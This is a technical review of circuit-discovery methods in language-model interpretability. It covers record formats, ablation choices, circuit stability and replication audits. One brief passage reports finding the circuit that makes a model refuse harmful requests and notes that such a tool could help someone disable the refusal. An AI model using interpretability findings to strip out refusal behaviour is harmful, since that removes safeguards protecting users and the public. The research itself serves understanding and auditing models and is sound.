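Six evaluation tests and seven application modules can read a CircuitScores record, whichever algorithm wrote it. The pruning module removes the components with the lowest scores, and the fact-editing module changes only MLP layers that belong to the circuit. Other modules steer the model, fine-tune selected parameters or store less important weights at lower precision. The test results go into a separate file, so someone who receives only the record won't know how well the circuit performed.

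Converting every result to the same form loses some information. ACDC finds a variable number of edges, which CircuitKIT has to convert into a fixed number of nodes. Seth and colleagues attribute ACDC's poor results in their tests to this conversion. The record's listed contents include neither edges nor labels for what each component does, although the library's diagrams show edges with scores. The record also identifies the task only by name, so a group studying its own data would have to share the prompts separately.

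### Two meanings of "neuron"

The granularity field has only two values, node and neuron, and "neuron" is ambiguous. By default, a neuron of an MLP layer is one dimension of the vector that the layer adds to the residual stream. Under another setting, it is one unit of the hidden layer, which is what most researchers mean by the word.

Attention heads raise a similar problem. Seth and colleagues describe an attention neuron as one of a head's internal channels. Each layer of Llama-3.2-1B has 32 heads of 64 channels and 8,192 hidden MLP units, which would make 10,240 neurons per layer. But they report 1,179,648 neurons across the 16 layers, or 73,728 per layer. That figure fits if each head counts as 2,048 neurons, one for every dimension of the residual stream it can write to. A second group that selected the wrong kind of neuron would change different parts of the model.

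### Results across methods and models

Seth and colleagues compared six algorithms on IOI in GPT-2 small. They scored each circuit on a scale like that of MIB's faithfulness, where 0 corresponds to the right name's lead in the counterfactual run and 1 to its lead on the original prompt. The patching test sets everything outside the circuit to its value from the counterfactual run, and the ablation test sets it to zero. The overlap column counts how many of 15 known IOI heads appear among the algorithm's 15 highest-scoring components.

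| Algorithm | Patching | Ablation | Known heads in top 15 | Time in seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EAP | 1.00 | 0.88 | 9 | 66 |
| EAP-IG | 1.00 | 0.70 | 9 | 87 |
| EAP-GP | 1.00 | 0.22 | 10 | 140 |
| ACDC | 0.21 | 0.04 | 2 | 3,322 |
| IBCircuit | 0.49 | 0.71 | 5 | 63 |
| CD-T | 0.89 | 1.00 | 0 | 25 |

CD-T does well on both tests, though none of the known heads are in its top 15 components. Seth and colleagues treat this as a faithful circuit that differs from the published one, but the tests and the top-15 ranking cover different sets of components. In the experiments that report circuit sizes, a sparsity of 0.3 removes 30 per cent of the components. At that setting, CD-T's circuit would have about 109 of the model's 156 nodes, probably including some of the known heads. In addition, twelve of the top 15 are MLP layers, which Wang and colleagues left out of their list, so those twelve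 could not have matched.

A sample printout in the CircuitKIT paper shows why the configuration belongs in the record. Like the earlier example, it covers EAP-IG on IOI in GPT-2 small, but its scores are 0.97 for patching and 0.33 for ablation instead of 1.00 and 0.70. It reports a circuit of 46 nodes, about 30 per cent of the model, and lists the model, task, algorithm and granularity. It omits the sparsity and the number of prompts, so a reader can't tell which setting caused the difference.

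The cross-model comparison uses only EAP-IG and covers IOI and the task of completing a date range with a later year. The last column compares the IOI circuit's result with that of a random circuit of the same size.

| Model | IOI: patching / ablation | Later year: patching / ablation | IOI: ratio to random circuit |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 1.00 / 0.70 | 0.97 / 0.70 | 2.1 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 0.91 / 0.54 | 0.98 / 0.81 | 3.4 |
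| Llama-3.2-1B | 1.00 / 0.35 | 1.00 / 0.65 | 7.2 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 1.00 / 0.24 | 0.95 / 0.86 | 1.2 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 1.00 / 0.80 | 1.00 / 0.96 | undefined |
| Phi-2 | 0.98 / 1.00 | 1.00 / 0.91 | 3.2 |

The ratio is undefined for Qwen because the random circuit didn't favour the right name. In Gemma, a random circuit achieved more than four-fifths of the discovered circuit's result, so the perfect patching score is weak evidence that EAP-IG chose the right components. A circuit that keeps most of the network can score well even when its components are poorly chosen.

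Seth and colleagues call six of the thirteen algorithms stable, meaning that they have tested these six on GPT-2, Llama, Gemma and Qwen models. The published results are narrower, with some beyond GPT-2 for EAP, EAP-IG, EAP-GP, IBCircuit and CD-T but none for ACDC. The other seven algorithms have been validated only for IOI in GPT-2.

The library also depends on version 2 of TransformerLens. Support for version 3, which processes weights differently by default, is still planned.

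### From scores to edits

A circuit that passes the patching test isn't necessarily a good guide to changing the model. Seth and colleagues used different scores to choose which 30 per cent of the heads and MLP blocks to remove from Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, then measured accuracy on BoolQ, a set of yes/no questions. The model kept 99 per cent of its accuracy with IBCircuit's scores but only 57 per cent with EAP-IG's, compared with 52 per cent with random choices. A standard pruning method that doesn't use circuits slightly improved accuracy.

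Among ten methods of choosing components, the methods with higher patching scores tended to do worse at pruning, with a rank correlation of −0.78. This result comes from one model and one task, and Seth and colleagues warn against generalising from it. In a fine-tuning experiment, training the top 30 per cent of components worked no better on average than training a random 30 per cent.

The choice of test can reverse a circuit's apparent function. Seth and colleagues looked for the circuit that makes Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct refuse harmful requests. When they replaced everything outside the circuit with values from harmless requests, 85 per cent of the difference between the model's responses to harmful and harmless requests remained. When they instead set everything outside the circuit to zero, the circuit favoured complying with the harmful requests. They report such results as negative scores,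 since cutting the scale off at zero would hide the reversal.

### The licence

CircuitKIT's code is public, but it is not open source in the usual sense. According to Seth and colleagues, its licence allows free use for research, evaluation, education and audit, but prohibits commercial exploitation and uses that weaken the safety behaviour of deployed models. They chose these limits because a tool that locates a refusal circuit could also help someone disable it.

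The restrictions make the library a difficult basis for a shared standard. Companies do much of the research in this field, and they would have to either decide whether their use counts as research or negotiate a commercial licence. Open-source projects that permit commercial use usually could not copy the code. Safety researchers who weaken a deployed model's refusals in order to study them might also need to check the terms.

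A group could avoid these problems by writing its own software for a record with the same six kinds of content. But to make the files compatible, it would need the exact field names and data types, which the paper does not specify.

### The six fields of a Manifestation Unit

A Manifestation Unit describes one component instead of one circuit. Chouman and colleagues created units for three networks: a face generator, a small image classifier and GPT-2 small. Their most complete examples come from the two image models. The example below describes a filter, a component of the classifier that detects a visual pattern.

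| Field | Content | Example |
|---|---|---|
| E, entity | the component's identifier | filter 0 in the first layer |
| S, semantics | concepts it responds to, with strengths | automobile (0.154), frog (0.142), truck (0.138) |
| R, relationships | components with related activity | filters 16 (0.75), 17 (0.74) and 3 (0.71) |
| D, dynamics | other statistics | average activation 0.128 |
| G, guidance | how to change its effect | amplify filter 0, with 16 and 17, to strengthen automobile and frog |
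| T, attention primitives | measures specific to attention heads | not used for filters |

Software fills in the fields. For the filters, R contains correlations between activations. Two filters are "synergistic" if their correlation is above 0.7 and "antagonistic" if it is below −0.5. Two filters can be active on the same images without either affecting the other, so a link in R is not an edge in a circuit. For GPT-2, R also draws on experiments that ablate pairs of heads together.

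The definition of S has a gap. Chouman and colleagues say that they rank the classes for each filter by selectivity, which they define as

selectivity = 1 − H(p) / log 10

where H(p) is the entropy of the filter's activity across the ten classes. Entropy measures how evenly the activity is spread, so the formula gives one number per filter and can't rank the classes. Yet the paper also gives filter 81 separate scores of 0.92 for dogs and 0.31 for cats, so the software presumably uses a different formula. Another group would need that formula to produce comparable units.

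S also depends on the list of concepts it draws from. For GPT-2, Chouman and colleagues first used 48 linguistic concepts, such as nouns and punctuation. With these, they identified the roles of only 3 of 16 attention heads that earlier studies had described. They then switched to four attention patterns, including attention to the previous token and to the indirect object, and identified 13. Some improvement was to be expected, because these patterns resemble the ones that researchers had used to define the heads' roles.

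### Searching the units

Manifestation Units are meant to let people search a network's components with ordinary questions, such as "Which dimensions relate to smiling?" The search looks up any identifier in the question, compares the rest of the question with short texts generated from the units, and passes the results to a language model that writes the answer.

On 50 questions for each image model, 89.6 per cent of the top five results were relevant for the face model and 96.8 per cent for the classifier. The figures were 18.0 and 20.4 per cent for a combination of keyword search (BM25) and meaning-based search, and 3.7 and 2.8 per cent for plain prose with the same statistics.

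Most of the gap comes from looking up identifiers, though Chouman and colleagues attribute it to the structure of the fields. Without that step, precision fell to 4.8 per cent for the face model and 26.0 per cent for the classifier. Twenty of the 50 questions named a component, so an exact match was bound to help. Chouman and colleagues also generated the correct answers from the units themselves, so the test measures whether the search finds the right record, not whether the record is true.

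### The random-partition test

The test on GPT-2 separates structure from content more carefully. It works like this:

1. Take the text generated for each of the model's 144 attention heads.
2. Divide it into two parts, either by field (S and R) or at random.
3. Rank the heads by how well their text matches a question about IOI.
4. Count how many of seven target heads are in the top 30.

The share of target heads found is the recall. The table also includes other combinations of fields from the same paper.

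| Text used in the search | Recall in top 30 |
|---|---|
| R alone | 0.429 |
| S and R | 0.411 |
| G, S and R | 0.375 |
| Whole unit together | 0.339 |
| Random splits of the text | 0.20 to 0.22 |
| All six fields | 0.196 |
| S alone | 0.143 |
| Keyword search | 0.143 |

Dividing the text by field found about 2.9 of the seven heads, compared with 1.5 for random splits, so the way the text is divided does seem to matter. But picking 30 of 144 heads at random should find 0.208 of the targets on average, which means that the random splits were useless rather than merely worse. (The paper's own figure for random heads is 0.304, probably because it averages only a few draws.)

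Chouman and colleagues conclude that S and R are the essential core of the record. In their tests, adding G made no significant difference, while E and D interfered with the search, which explains why the full set of six fields did no better than chance. Searching the whole unit together, apparently as a single text, worked better than searching all six fields separately, which weakens the claim that more structure helps.

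The case for S is less clear than for R. Chouman and colleagues found that removing S from the combination of G, S and R significantly reduced recall, but R alone did slightly better than S and R together. The single-field scores may come from a different set of questions, so this small difference doesn't prove that S is useless. S and R were also the best-scoring combination on these seven heads, which gives them an advantage over random splits that weren't selected for their scores.

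E and D are still useful in a record. E makes the exact lookup possible, and D contains numbers that another group might want to check. They interfere with a search only when it treats them as descriptions of what a head does.

### Changing the components that the search finds

Chouman and colleagues tested whether the filters retrieved for a class control the image classifier's predictions. They tried to change the prediction from each of the ten classes to each of the others by multiplying the activations of eight filters by 30, 50 or 70. The prediction changed to the target class in 76.3 per cent of 270 trials, compared with 6.7 per cent for random filters.

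The ranking in S contributed to this result. Filter 81 responds to both dogs and cats, but amplifying it would do more to produce a dog than a cat. Using only filters whose strongest class was the target raised the success rate from 58.9 to 76.3 per cent.

Amplification this strong has the same weakness as the steering in the Dallas example, so the ablation test is better evidence that the classifier normally relies on these filters. Zeroing the eight filters for a class lowered accuracy on images of that class from 100 to 61.7 per cent, while zeroing random filters lowered it by only 3.6 points.

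The evidence for GPT-2 is weaker. Across five measures, changing the retrieved heads had 1.75 to 4.49 times the effect of changing the same number of random heads. The ratio was lowest for IOI, where the 30 retrieved heads restored 41 per cent of the right name's lead, compared with 23 per cent for random heads. With only seven heads, the search did no better than chance. The retrieved heads restored 3.7 per cent of the lead, compared with about 5 per cent for random heads and 11.7 per cent for the seven target heads.

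Chouman and colleagues also found no field whose heads had significantly more effect on IOI than randomly chosen heads. They conclude that, for GPT-2, the units help people find heads but don't establish what those heads cause.

### The "name movers" in layers 7 to 9

Chouman and colleagues say that their search recovered five of seven "name-mover heads" in layers 7 to 9 of GPT-2 small, and they cite the IOI circuit as the source of the seven. Wang and colleagues' IOI paper does not contain such a group. Only two of its three name movers, 9.6 and 9.9, are in those layers, and the circuit's heads in layers 7 and 8 are all S-inhibition heads. Including backup name movers brings the total for layers 7 to 9 to only four.

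An appendix to the Manifestation Units paper correctly gives the same three name movers and four S-inhibition heads as the IOI paper. The paper doesn't list the seven targets, but if they all belong to the IOI circuit, they must include heads with other roles. The search might have found parts of the circuit, but it did not recover five name movers.

The number five is also hard to reconcile with the recall of 0.411, which corresponds to an average of fewer than three heads over eight phrasings of the question. Five might be the result for the best phrasing. The paper also claims 1.75 times the recall of random heads, but its recall figures give a ratio of 1.35. The 1.75 matches the path-patching experiment instead.

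A role field alone would not have prevented this mistake, because an author could still have entered the wrong role. But if the record had listed the target heads by address, a reader could have checked them against the IOI circuit in a few minutes.

### What each record would give another group

The two proposals cover different parts of a circuit description.

| | CircuitScores | Manifestation Unit |
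|---|---|---|
| Subject | one circuit search | one component |
| Importance for a particular task | a score for every component | no dedicated field |
| What a component responds to | not included | S |
| Connections | no edges among the listed contents | R, mostly correlations |
| How the search was run | algorithm and configuration | not included |
| How to change the component | left to the application modules | G |

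For the indirect object identification (IOI) task, a CircuitScores record could show that head 9.9 is important and identify the algorithm that found it. A Manifestation Unit for the same head could add that it attends to the indirect object. The two records together would still not show that head 8.10 acts through the query of head 9.9.

Neither paper reports that another group has adopted its format. CircuitKIT's results show that different parts of one library can exchange a record, and the Nara group created and searched its units itself. Neither team asked outside researchers to reproduce the original result from a record, which would be the most direct test of a format meant for sharing.

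## Why circuits found for the same behaviour differ

Two groups can study the same behaviour in the same model, use the same format and still report different circuits. One of them may have made a mistake, or they may have used different ablations or prompts. Some networks also contain several circuits that pass the same test.

### Edge overlap

Studies of this problem usually compare circuits by edge overlap, which most papers call the Jaccard index:

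edge overlap = number of edges in both circuits / number of edges in either circuit

The result is 1 if the circuits are identical and 0 if they have no edge in common. Suppose two groups each publish four edges of the IOI circuit:

| Group A | Group B |
|---|---|
| 7.3 to 9.9 | 7.3 to 9.9 |
| 8.6 to 9.9 | 7.9 to 9.9 |
| 9.9 to output | 9.9 to output |
| 10.0 to output | 9.6 to output |

The two lists share two of their six distinct edges, an overlap of 0.33. Both groups are still describing the same mechanism, because 7.3, 7.9 and 8.6 are all S-inhibition heads and 9.6, 9.9 and 10.0 are all name movers.

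Overlap also depends on circuit size. If a 10-edge circuit lies entirely inside a 40-edge circuit, their overlap is only 0.25, although the two don't conflict. For comparison, two circuits that each contain a random 5 per cent of a network's edges would have an overlap of about 0.03.

### The choice of ablation

Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, list six choices that together define an ablation:

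1. the units, such as heads, neurons or features
2. whether to replace a node's whole output, a single edge or a complete path
3. the replacement value
4. the token positions
5. the direction of patching
6. whether to ablate the circuit or everything outside it.

They compared seven published studies, and no two had made the same six choices.

They then retested the IOI circuit, which had kept 87 per cent of the right name's lead in the original test. Ablating edges instead of whole nodes raised the score. When they also kept to the circuit's token positions, the median score was well over 100 per cent, even though this version of the test best matches the circuit Wang and colleagues described. Using values from another prompt instead of averages lowered the score, as did ablating at every token position. Some combinations gave scores below zero, meaning the circuit scored the wrong name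 above the right one.

A circuit's score also depends on whether researchers average the leads before or after converting them to percentages. Suppose the full model's lead is 4 points on one prompt and 1 on another, and the circuit's lead is 3 and 2. Averaging the leads first gives 2.5 out of 2.5, or 100 per cent. Calculating a percentage for each prompt first gives 75 and 200, with an average of about 138. Wang and colleagues averaged the leads first, and Miller and colleagues got substantially higher scores by calculating the percentages first.

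The kind of ablation used can change which edges belong in the circuit. Miller and colleagues show this with a tiny transformer compiled from a known program that reports what share of the characters so far are "x". One edge carries only the position of each token to an attention head, as far as the head's computation is concerned. Setting the edge to zero destroys this information, so under that ablation the edge belongs in the circuit. Replacing its value with one from another prompt changes nothing, because the positions are the same in every prompt, so under this ablation the edge doesn't belong. Three discovery algorithms had appeared to miss part of the true circuit in such models, but all three recovered it perfectly once the researchers defined the true circuit with the same kind of ablation that the algorithms used.

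The IOI task has a similar ambiguity. A circuit found with zero ablation has to include whatever makes the model output a name. Ablating with averages over similar sentences preserves the information that the next word is a name, so a circuit found that way only has to explain which name the model outputs. MIB avoids this ambiguity by having everyone use the same counterfactuals.

A circuit's measured accuracy also depends on whether researchers testing a list of edges keep only those edges or every outgoing edge of the components involved. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, keeping every outgoing edge raised the accuracy of the same list by 22 percentage points in the smallest model and 85 in the largest.

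Miller and colleagues found that the IOI circuit's scores varied widely from prompt to prompt, with a few reaching tens of thousands of per cent, and took this as a sign that the circuit fails on many prompts. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (Wu, Tonin and Cevher, 2026) argues instead that the extreme scores come mostly from dividing by a very small number. For example, if the full model's preference changes by 0.01 between a prompt and its counterfactual, and the circuit's changes by 0.11, the circuit scores 1,100 per cent although the two changes differ by 0.1.

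In their experiments, the worst scores tended to come from prompts on which the full model's preference hardly changed, even though the gap before division tended to be larger on the other prompts. They tested automatically discovered circuits and used a slightly different formula, so the explanation may not account for every outlier in the IOI study. It also doesn't explain why the average score changes with the ablation.

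### The sample of prompts

A circuit for a whole task depends on average effects over a sample of prompts. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, which first appeared in October 2025, measured how much those effects vary. For GPT-2 small, they calculated the exact effect of every edge on every prompt. The standard deviation of an edge's effect was often about half its mean. With EAP's faster gradient estimates, it was often larger than the mean. (The main text says this experiment used IOI, but the caption of its chart names Greater-Than, the task of completing a date range with a later year. The paper's list of limitations mentions both.)

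The average can be reliable despite this variation. If the standard deviation is half the mean, an average over 100 independent prompts has a standard error of 5 per cent of the mean. An error of that size would rarely remove a strong edge from the circuit, but it could easily change which edges fall just above the cut-off.

Méloux and colleagues used bootstrapping to test the effect on whole circuits. They resampled their existing prompts with replacement 100 times and ran EAP-IG on each sample. They also tried paraphrased prompts and new datasets for the same task. The table shows results averaged over GPT-2 small and two versions of Llama-3.2-1B. Circuit error is the share of prompts on which the circuit and the full model give different answers.

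| Change to the prompts | Mean edge overlap | Circuit error |
|---|---|---|
| Bootstrap resampling | 0.56 | 0.44 |
| New datasets | 0.79 | 0.30 |
| Paraphrasing | 0.80 | 0.15 |

Two circuits of equal size with an overlap of 0.56 share about 72 per cent of their edges. Surprisingly, resampling the original prompts changed the circuit more than paraphrasing them did. Méloux and colleagues suggest that the general mechanism is fairly robust to changes in the prompts, while individual edges fluctuate with sampling noise. But the two tests are not quite comparable, because they didn't paraphrase the prompts for one of their three tasks, and a bootstrap sample omits more than a third of the original prompts on average.

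The settings of the discovery method also affect which circuit is found. For Greater-Than in the instruction-tuned Llama model, one version of EAP-IG found 28 edges. Another version, which took the median effect instead of the sum and used a different replacement value, found 10. The published overlap of 0.086 means they shared only 3 edges, yet each circuit disagreed with the model on about 20 per cent of prompts. A third version found 16 edges, and its overlap with the 28-edge circuit was 0.57, which equals 16/28 and means the smaller circuit lies entirely inside the larger one.

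The low overlaps for IOI in the same model are weaker evidence. Those circuits had 3 to 12 edges and disagreed with the model on 69 to 82 per cent of prompts. Because they mostly failed to reproduce the behaviour, the differences between them reveal little about how the model produces it.

A better scoring method can remove some of the instability. Wu and colleagues propose CEAP, which multiplies the slope at each step by the change during that step and adds the results, whereas EAP-IG multiplies the average slope by the total change. In the earlier example, the slopes are 0, 0.1, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.9 and the total change is 3, so EAP-IG gives a score of 1.2. If the activation rises by 2 in the first step, by 1 in the second and then stays constant, CEAP gives 2 × 0 + 1 × 0.1 = 0.1, because the steep slopes come after the activation has stopped changing.

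For each task, they drew four samples of 1,000 prompts from a pool of about 10,000 and compared the resulting circuits. The circuits found with CEAP overlapped more than those found with EAP-IG, or about as much, and were about as faithful. Some of the variation that Méloux and colleagues measured therefore seems to come from the estimation method, not from the model.

### The wording of the prompts

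Wu and colleagues also looked at prompt templates, the fixed sentence patterns that researchers fill with different words. For subject-verb agreement, in which the model has to follow "The books on the table" with a plural verb, they found a circuit for each of 1,000 prompts and compared every pair. In GPT-2 small, the templates fell into two groups. Circuits overlapped substantially within a group but shared almost no edges across groups. Circuits also varied by template for IOI and Greater-Than, and in Pythia-160M.

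This result is compatible with the overlap of 0.80 for paraphrased prompts because Méloux and colleagues averaged over a dataset before choosing edges, so one circuit could include edges for several templates. Wu and colleagues looked at one prompt at a time, which makes the differences between templates easier to see.

One paper concludes that a complete circuit for a task may be unattainable, since people can phrase a task in countless ways. It also reports tests on models trained to have few non-zero weights, which might force different prompt templates to share a circuit. Overlap between templates did rise as the weights became sparser, but in one comparison overlap between unrelated tasks rose by a similar amount, so the extra sharing could mean only that each component was used for more tasks.

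Rai, Geva and Yao (2026), in *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, used a more direct test. They created 32 variants of four tasks, for example by adding a third person to the IOI sentence or changing it from active to passive. They used EAP-IG to find a circuit for each variant, keeping 5 per cent of the network's edges, then tested whether the circuit was also faithful on another variant of the same task. The table shows all 136 pairs from the three models.

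| Result | Pairs | Median edge overlap |
|---|---|---|
| Both circuits transfer | 43 | 0.54 |
| Only one transfers | 86 | 0.55 |
| Neither transfers | 7 | 0.45 |

The differences in faithfulness can be large. In one task, the model is given a list of objects and the boxes that contain them, and must name the object in a particular box. In Qwen2.5-7B, a circuit found on questions about the first object had a faithfulness of 0.93 on those questions but 0.27 on questions about the eighth.

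The totals mostly reflect this task, which supplied 101 of the 136 pairs. IOI supplied 21, of which 3 transferred both ways, 14 one way and 4 neither. Rai and colleagues counted a transfer as failed if the loss of faithfulness was larger than expected from the choice of test prompts. That margin doesn't allow for the choice of prompts used to find the circuit, so sampling noise may explain some of the smaller failures.

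A circuit can score well overall and still combine two mechanisms, so someone who sees only the circuit and its scores could easily mistake them for one. When Rai and colleagues mixed addition problems with the box task in equal numbers, EAP-IG returned a single circuit for Llama-3.1-8B with a faithfulness of 0.92 on addition and 0.70 on boxes. The circuit found on addition alone scored −0.17 on boxes, and the one found on boxes alone scored 0.12 on addition. The two separate circuits together contained 98 per cent of the mixed circuit's edges.

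Rai and colleagues suggest grouping prompts before looking for circuits. Their method scores the edges for each prompt, clusters prompts with similar scores and finds a circuit for each cluster. They treat the clusters as hypotheses about the model's mechanisms, which can be tested by checking whether each circuit works on the other clusters.

### When several circuits pass the same test

Two groups could agree on the ablation, prompts and wording and still find different circuits. A small network invented for this purpose shows how. It takes two inputs, a and b, each 0 or 1, and should answer 1 only if exactly one of them is 1. This function is called XOR. The network has four hidden neurons:

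- p = max(0, a − b)
- q = max(0, b − a)
- r = max(0, a + b)
- s = max(0, a + b − 1)

It adds them up as p + q + r − 2s and answers 1 if the total is above 0.5.

| a, b | p + q | r − 2s | Total | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0, 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| 1, 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| 1, 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

If one group sets r and s to zero, p and q still give the right answer every time, and if another group sets p and q to zero, r and s do too. Each group can report a six-edge circuit that is always right, and the two circuits share no edges. They also describe different algorithms. The circuit with p and q checks whether one input is larger than the other, while the circuit with r and s counts the ones and cancels the count if there are two.

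Wang and colleagues' completeness test would reveal this omission, because removing p and q disables the first group's circuit but not the network. Someone who ablated only p and q to stop the network from computing XOR would find that it still gave the same answers.

Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, searched for circuits in trained networks small enough to check every possibility. In one network, which had two hidden layers of three neurons each and was trained on XOR, they found 85 circuits that computed the function perfectly. For each circuit, they found an average of about 536 ways to interpret its neurons as logic gates, such as AND or OR, while remaining consistent with the activations.

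Some of these readings may differ only trivially, because the paper's definition doesn't fix which activations count as 1 and which as 0. The same neuron could be read as "a and not b" or as the opposite. But the researchers also started from two candidate algorithms and searched the network for each. Both fitted with an interchange intervention accuracy of 100 per cent, and each fitted in more than one place.

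Statisticians call a quantity non-identifiable if no amount of data can determine its value, and Méloux and colleagues apply the term to explanations of networks. XOR has only four possible inputs, so more data could not have reduced the 85 circuits to one. Only an extra requirement, such as completeness, could do so. Méloux and colleagues also discuss a less strict position, in which several explanations are acceptable if each helps people predict or control the network.

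Bootstrapping can't show whether a large model's circuits are non-identifiable. If the method finds different circuits in different samples, they may be equally valid, or the method may need more prompts. The variance study makes the same distinction and doesn't claim that its results prove non-identifiability.

### Different edges, one mechanism

The June 2026 study *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* gives evidence that circuits with different edges can perform the same computation. In its main task, models continue a repeated sequence of tokens, the kind of copying that induction heads perform. The researchers varied only how common the tokens were in the model's training data. They used four frequency bands and a mixed control, and ran the ACDC algorithm on three samples for each of these five conditions. Repeating this in five Pythia models, from 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters, produced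 75 circuits.

In the largest model, circuits from the same band had an average overlap of 0.385, and circuits from different bands had 0.366. The gap was small but statistically reliable, and all five models had one. Someone who compared only the edges might conclude that the model has partly separate mechanisms for rare and common tokens. Several experiments count against that conclusion:

- The researchers took the edges that appeared in all five conditions and added the edges found for only one band. In the largest model, this raised accuracy by 76 percentage points on that band and by 73 on the others. The same number of random edges raised it by 1.
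- Edges that appeared in at least three of the five conditions were enough to recover at least 99 per cent of the missing accuracy in the four larger models.
- The researchers replaced the model's residual stream at the last token with one from a prompt in another band. In the four larger models, the output matched the other prompt's answer at least 94 per cent of the time, and swaps within a band did no better.

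These experiments would mean little if the method could not detect separate mechanisms. To test whether it could, the researchers trained small transformers to follow one of two rules, either copying an answer from the prompt or recalling a memorised one, depending on the prompt's first token. In six of these models, separate ablations confirmed that the rules used different parts of the network. Circuits for the same rule had an overlap of 0.79, compared with 0.21 for different rules, and the edges specific to one rule did not help with the other.

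The evidence is strong for this copying task, but the circuits were not fully interchangeable. In the largest model, circuits found on rarer tokens scored 92 per cent on common ones, while those found on common tokens scored only 72 per cent on rarer ones. The study's explanation is that the circuits for rarer tokens were larger. ACDC keeps or drops an edge at all token positions at once, so a mechanism that used the same edges at different positions would be hard to detect. A smaller replication on subject-verb agreement gave similar results for the band-specific edges, which helped other bands 94 to 99 per cent as much as their own.

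These findings weaken the argument from templates more than the argument from task variants. Wu and colleagues rely mainly on low overlap, which is not enough to show that two mechanisms differ, although it is harder to dismiss when the circuits divide so clearly by template. Rai and colleagues showed that circuits for some variants worked worse on others. Their results are compatible with the copying study, because changing a token's frequency does not change the rule for copying it, whereas adding a third person to an IOI sentence may require the model to do something different. Their table also shows that overlap alone reveals little, since the median overlap was almost the same whether one circuit transferred or both did.

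High overlap between circuits can also be misleading, because two groups could list the same edge but be describing different information. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* cites work by Franco and colleagues in which a name mover head kept its role across different IOI templates but carried different internal signals.

### Fields that would make circuits comparable

A circuit description would need several extra fields for another group to tell these cases apart:

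- **Ablation:** all six choices, the order in which the authors averaged the scores, and the spread of scores across prompts.
- **Resampling stability:** the number of prompts and resamples, the size of each circuit and the mean overlap between them. The record should also give the share of resamples in which each edge appeared, so that readers can tell an edge found 98 times in 100 from one found 12 times. For circuits made of features, the resamples should all use the same dictionary, since features often don't recur in another one.
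- **Prompt templates:** the text of each template, the number of prompts that used it and the circuit's faithfulness on those prompts alone.
- **Transfer:** the circuit's scores on other variants of the task and, where another group has published a circuit, on that group's prompts.
- **Alternatives:** any other circuits that passed the same test, with the result of ablating each one.

Méloux and colleagues tentatively suggest calling a circuit stable only if its mean overlap is above 0.8 across at least 100 bootstrap resamples. That is practical for fast methods such as EAP-IG but slow for ACDC. The 75 circuits in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* took about 736 hours of GPU time, or nearly 10 hours each, so 100 resamples of a single circuit would take about 1,000 hours at that rate. That paper recommends a smaller minimum of three extractions, or five for models with at least a billion parameters,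 keeping only the edges that appear in most of them.

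## Repeating and auditing published circuits

Researchers can repeat published work on circuits in three ways:

- rerun the original code on the same model, which checks that the code produces the published numbers
- write new code from the paper, which also exposes bugs and missing details
- test the claim on new prompts or another model, which checks how widely it holds.

Researchers use the term "reproduction" in conflicting ways. Lan and colleagues call an exact repeat of an experiment a replication and a repeat under varied conditions a reproduction, while others call the exact repeat a reproduction.

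### Repeating a study of attention heads

Dotsinski, Thakur and colleagues (2025), in *On the Generalizability of "Competition of Mechanisms"*, repeated a 2024 study by Ortu and colleagues. A typical prompt is "Redefine: iPhone was developed by Google. iPhone was developed by". The model can either copy "Google" from the prompt or recall "Apple". Ortu and colleagues had traced the outcome to a few attention heads in GPT-2 small and Pythia 6.9B.

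Ortu and colleagues made their code public, but it was scattered across several branches of the repository, and many scripts needed significant changes before they would run. The data had a more serious problem. They wrote that they had kept only prompts that each model completed correctly without the "Redefine" sentence, but GPT-2 small completed only 5,179 of its 10,000 prompts correctly, and Pythia completed 9,137.

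After Dotsinski and colleagues repaired the code and filtered the prompts again, the main findings held in both models. But in Pythia, neither the new results nor the original ones supported the claim that the fact is stored at the position of the subject, such as "iPhone".

A tidier release would have prevented the trouble with the code, but not the data error, because the paper described the filter incorrectly rather than leaving it out. Publishing each model's answer to every prompt would have let readers notice that error.

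The main intervention in GPT-2 small multiplies the attention from heads 10.7 and 11.10 to "Google" by five. These heads are the negative name movers of the IOI circuit, which lower the score of the name they attend to. The intervention raised the share of factual answers from 5 to 46 per cent. Dotsinski and colleagues call it ablation, although it strengthens the heads' attention, so a group that followed the word instead of the formula would run nearly the opposite experiment.

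The findings were weaker in other settings:

- In Llama 3.1 8B, the same method found no small group of heads with a comparable effect. Changing the most influential heads raised the share of factual answers only from 15 to 22 per cent.
- Turning the second sentence into a question raised the share in GPT-2 small to 50 per cent with no change to the heads.
- More than half of the original GPT-2 prompts concerned vehicles or electronics, where the product's name often contains the answer, as in "Honda Aviator". Strengthening the two heads made factual answers the majority in only three subject categories.

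A breakdown of the prompts by subject would have revealed the imbalance, but showing that the result depended on it required new experiments.

### An AI evaluator for thirty projects

Bai, Baumgartner and colleagues (2026), in *The Story is Not the Science*, tested interpretability research on a larger scale. They evaluated 30 projects of three kinds:

- Ten were replication tasks. An AI agent received the goal and hypothesis of a known study, then planned, coded and wrote up its own experiment. The tasks included IOI, acronyms, comparing years, induction heads and modular addition.
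- Ten were open-ended questions, which the agent also investigated. Examples are how a model represents sarcasm and how it recognises a question it can't answer.
- Ten were code repositories by human researchers, including Meng and colleagues' work on locating facts in GPT models.

The evaluator, MechEvalAgent, runs on Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code. It reads each project's plan, code and report, and runs the code. It also repeats the experiment in a fresh session without access to the report, so it can't copy the published results. A separate agent then compares the two sets of results.

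| Part of the checklist | Main checks |
|---|---|
| Coherence | The conclusions match the results, the code follows the plan, the effects are large enough to matter, the choices have reasons, and key results come with a measure of uncertainty |
| Reproducibility | The code runs, computes the right thing and contains nothing redundant or irrelevant; a repeat gives results within 5 per cent and the same conclusions |
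| Generalisability | At least one example supports the finding in a new model and on new data; any new method also works on a similar task |

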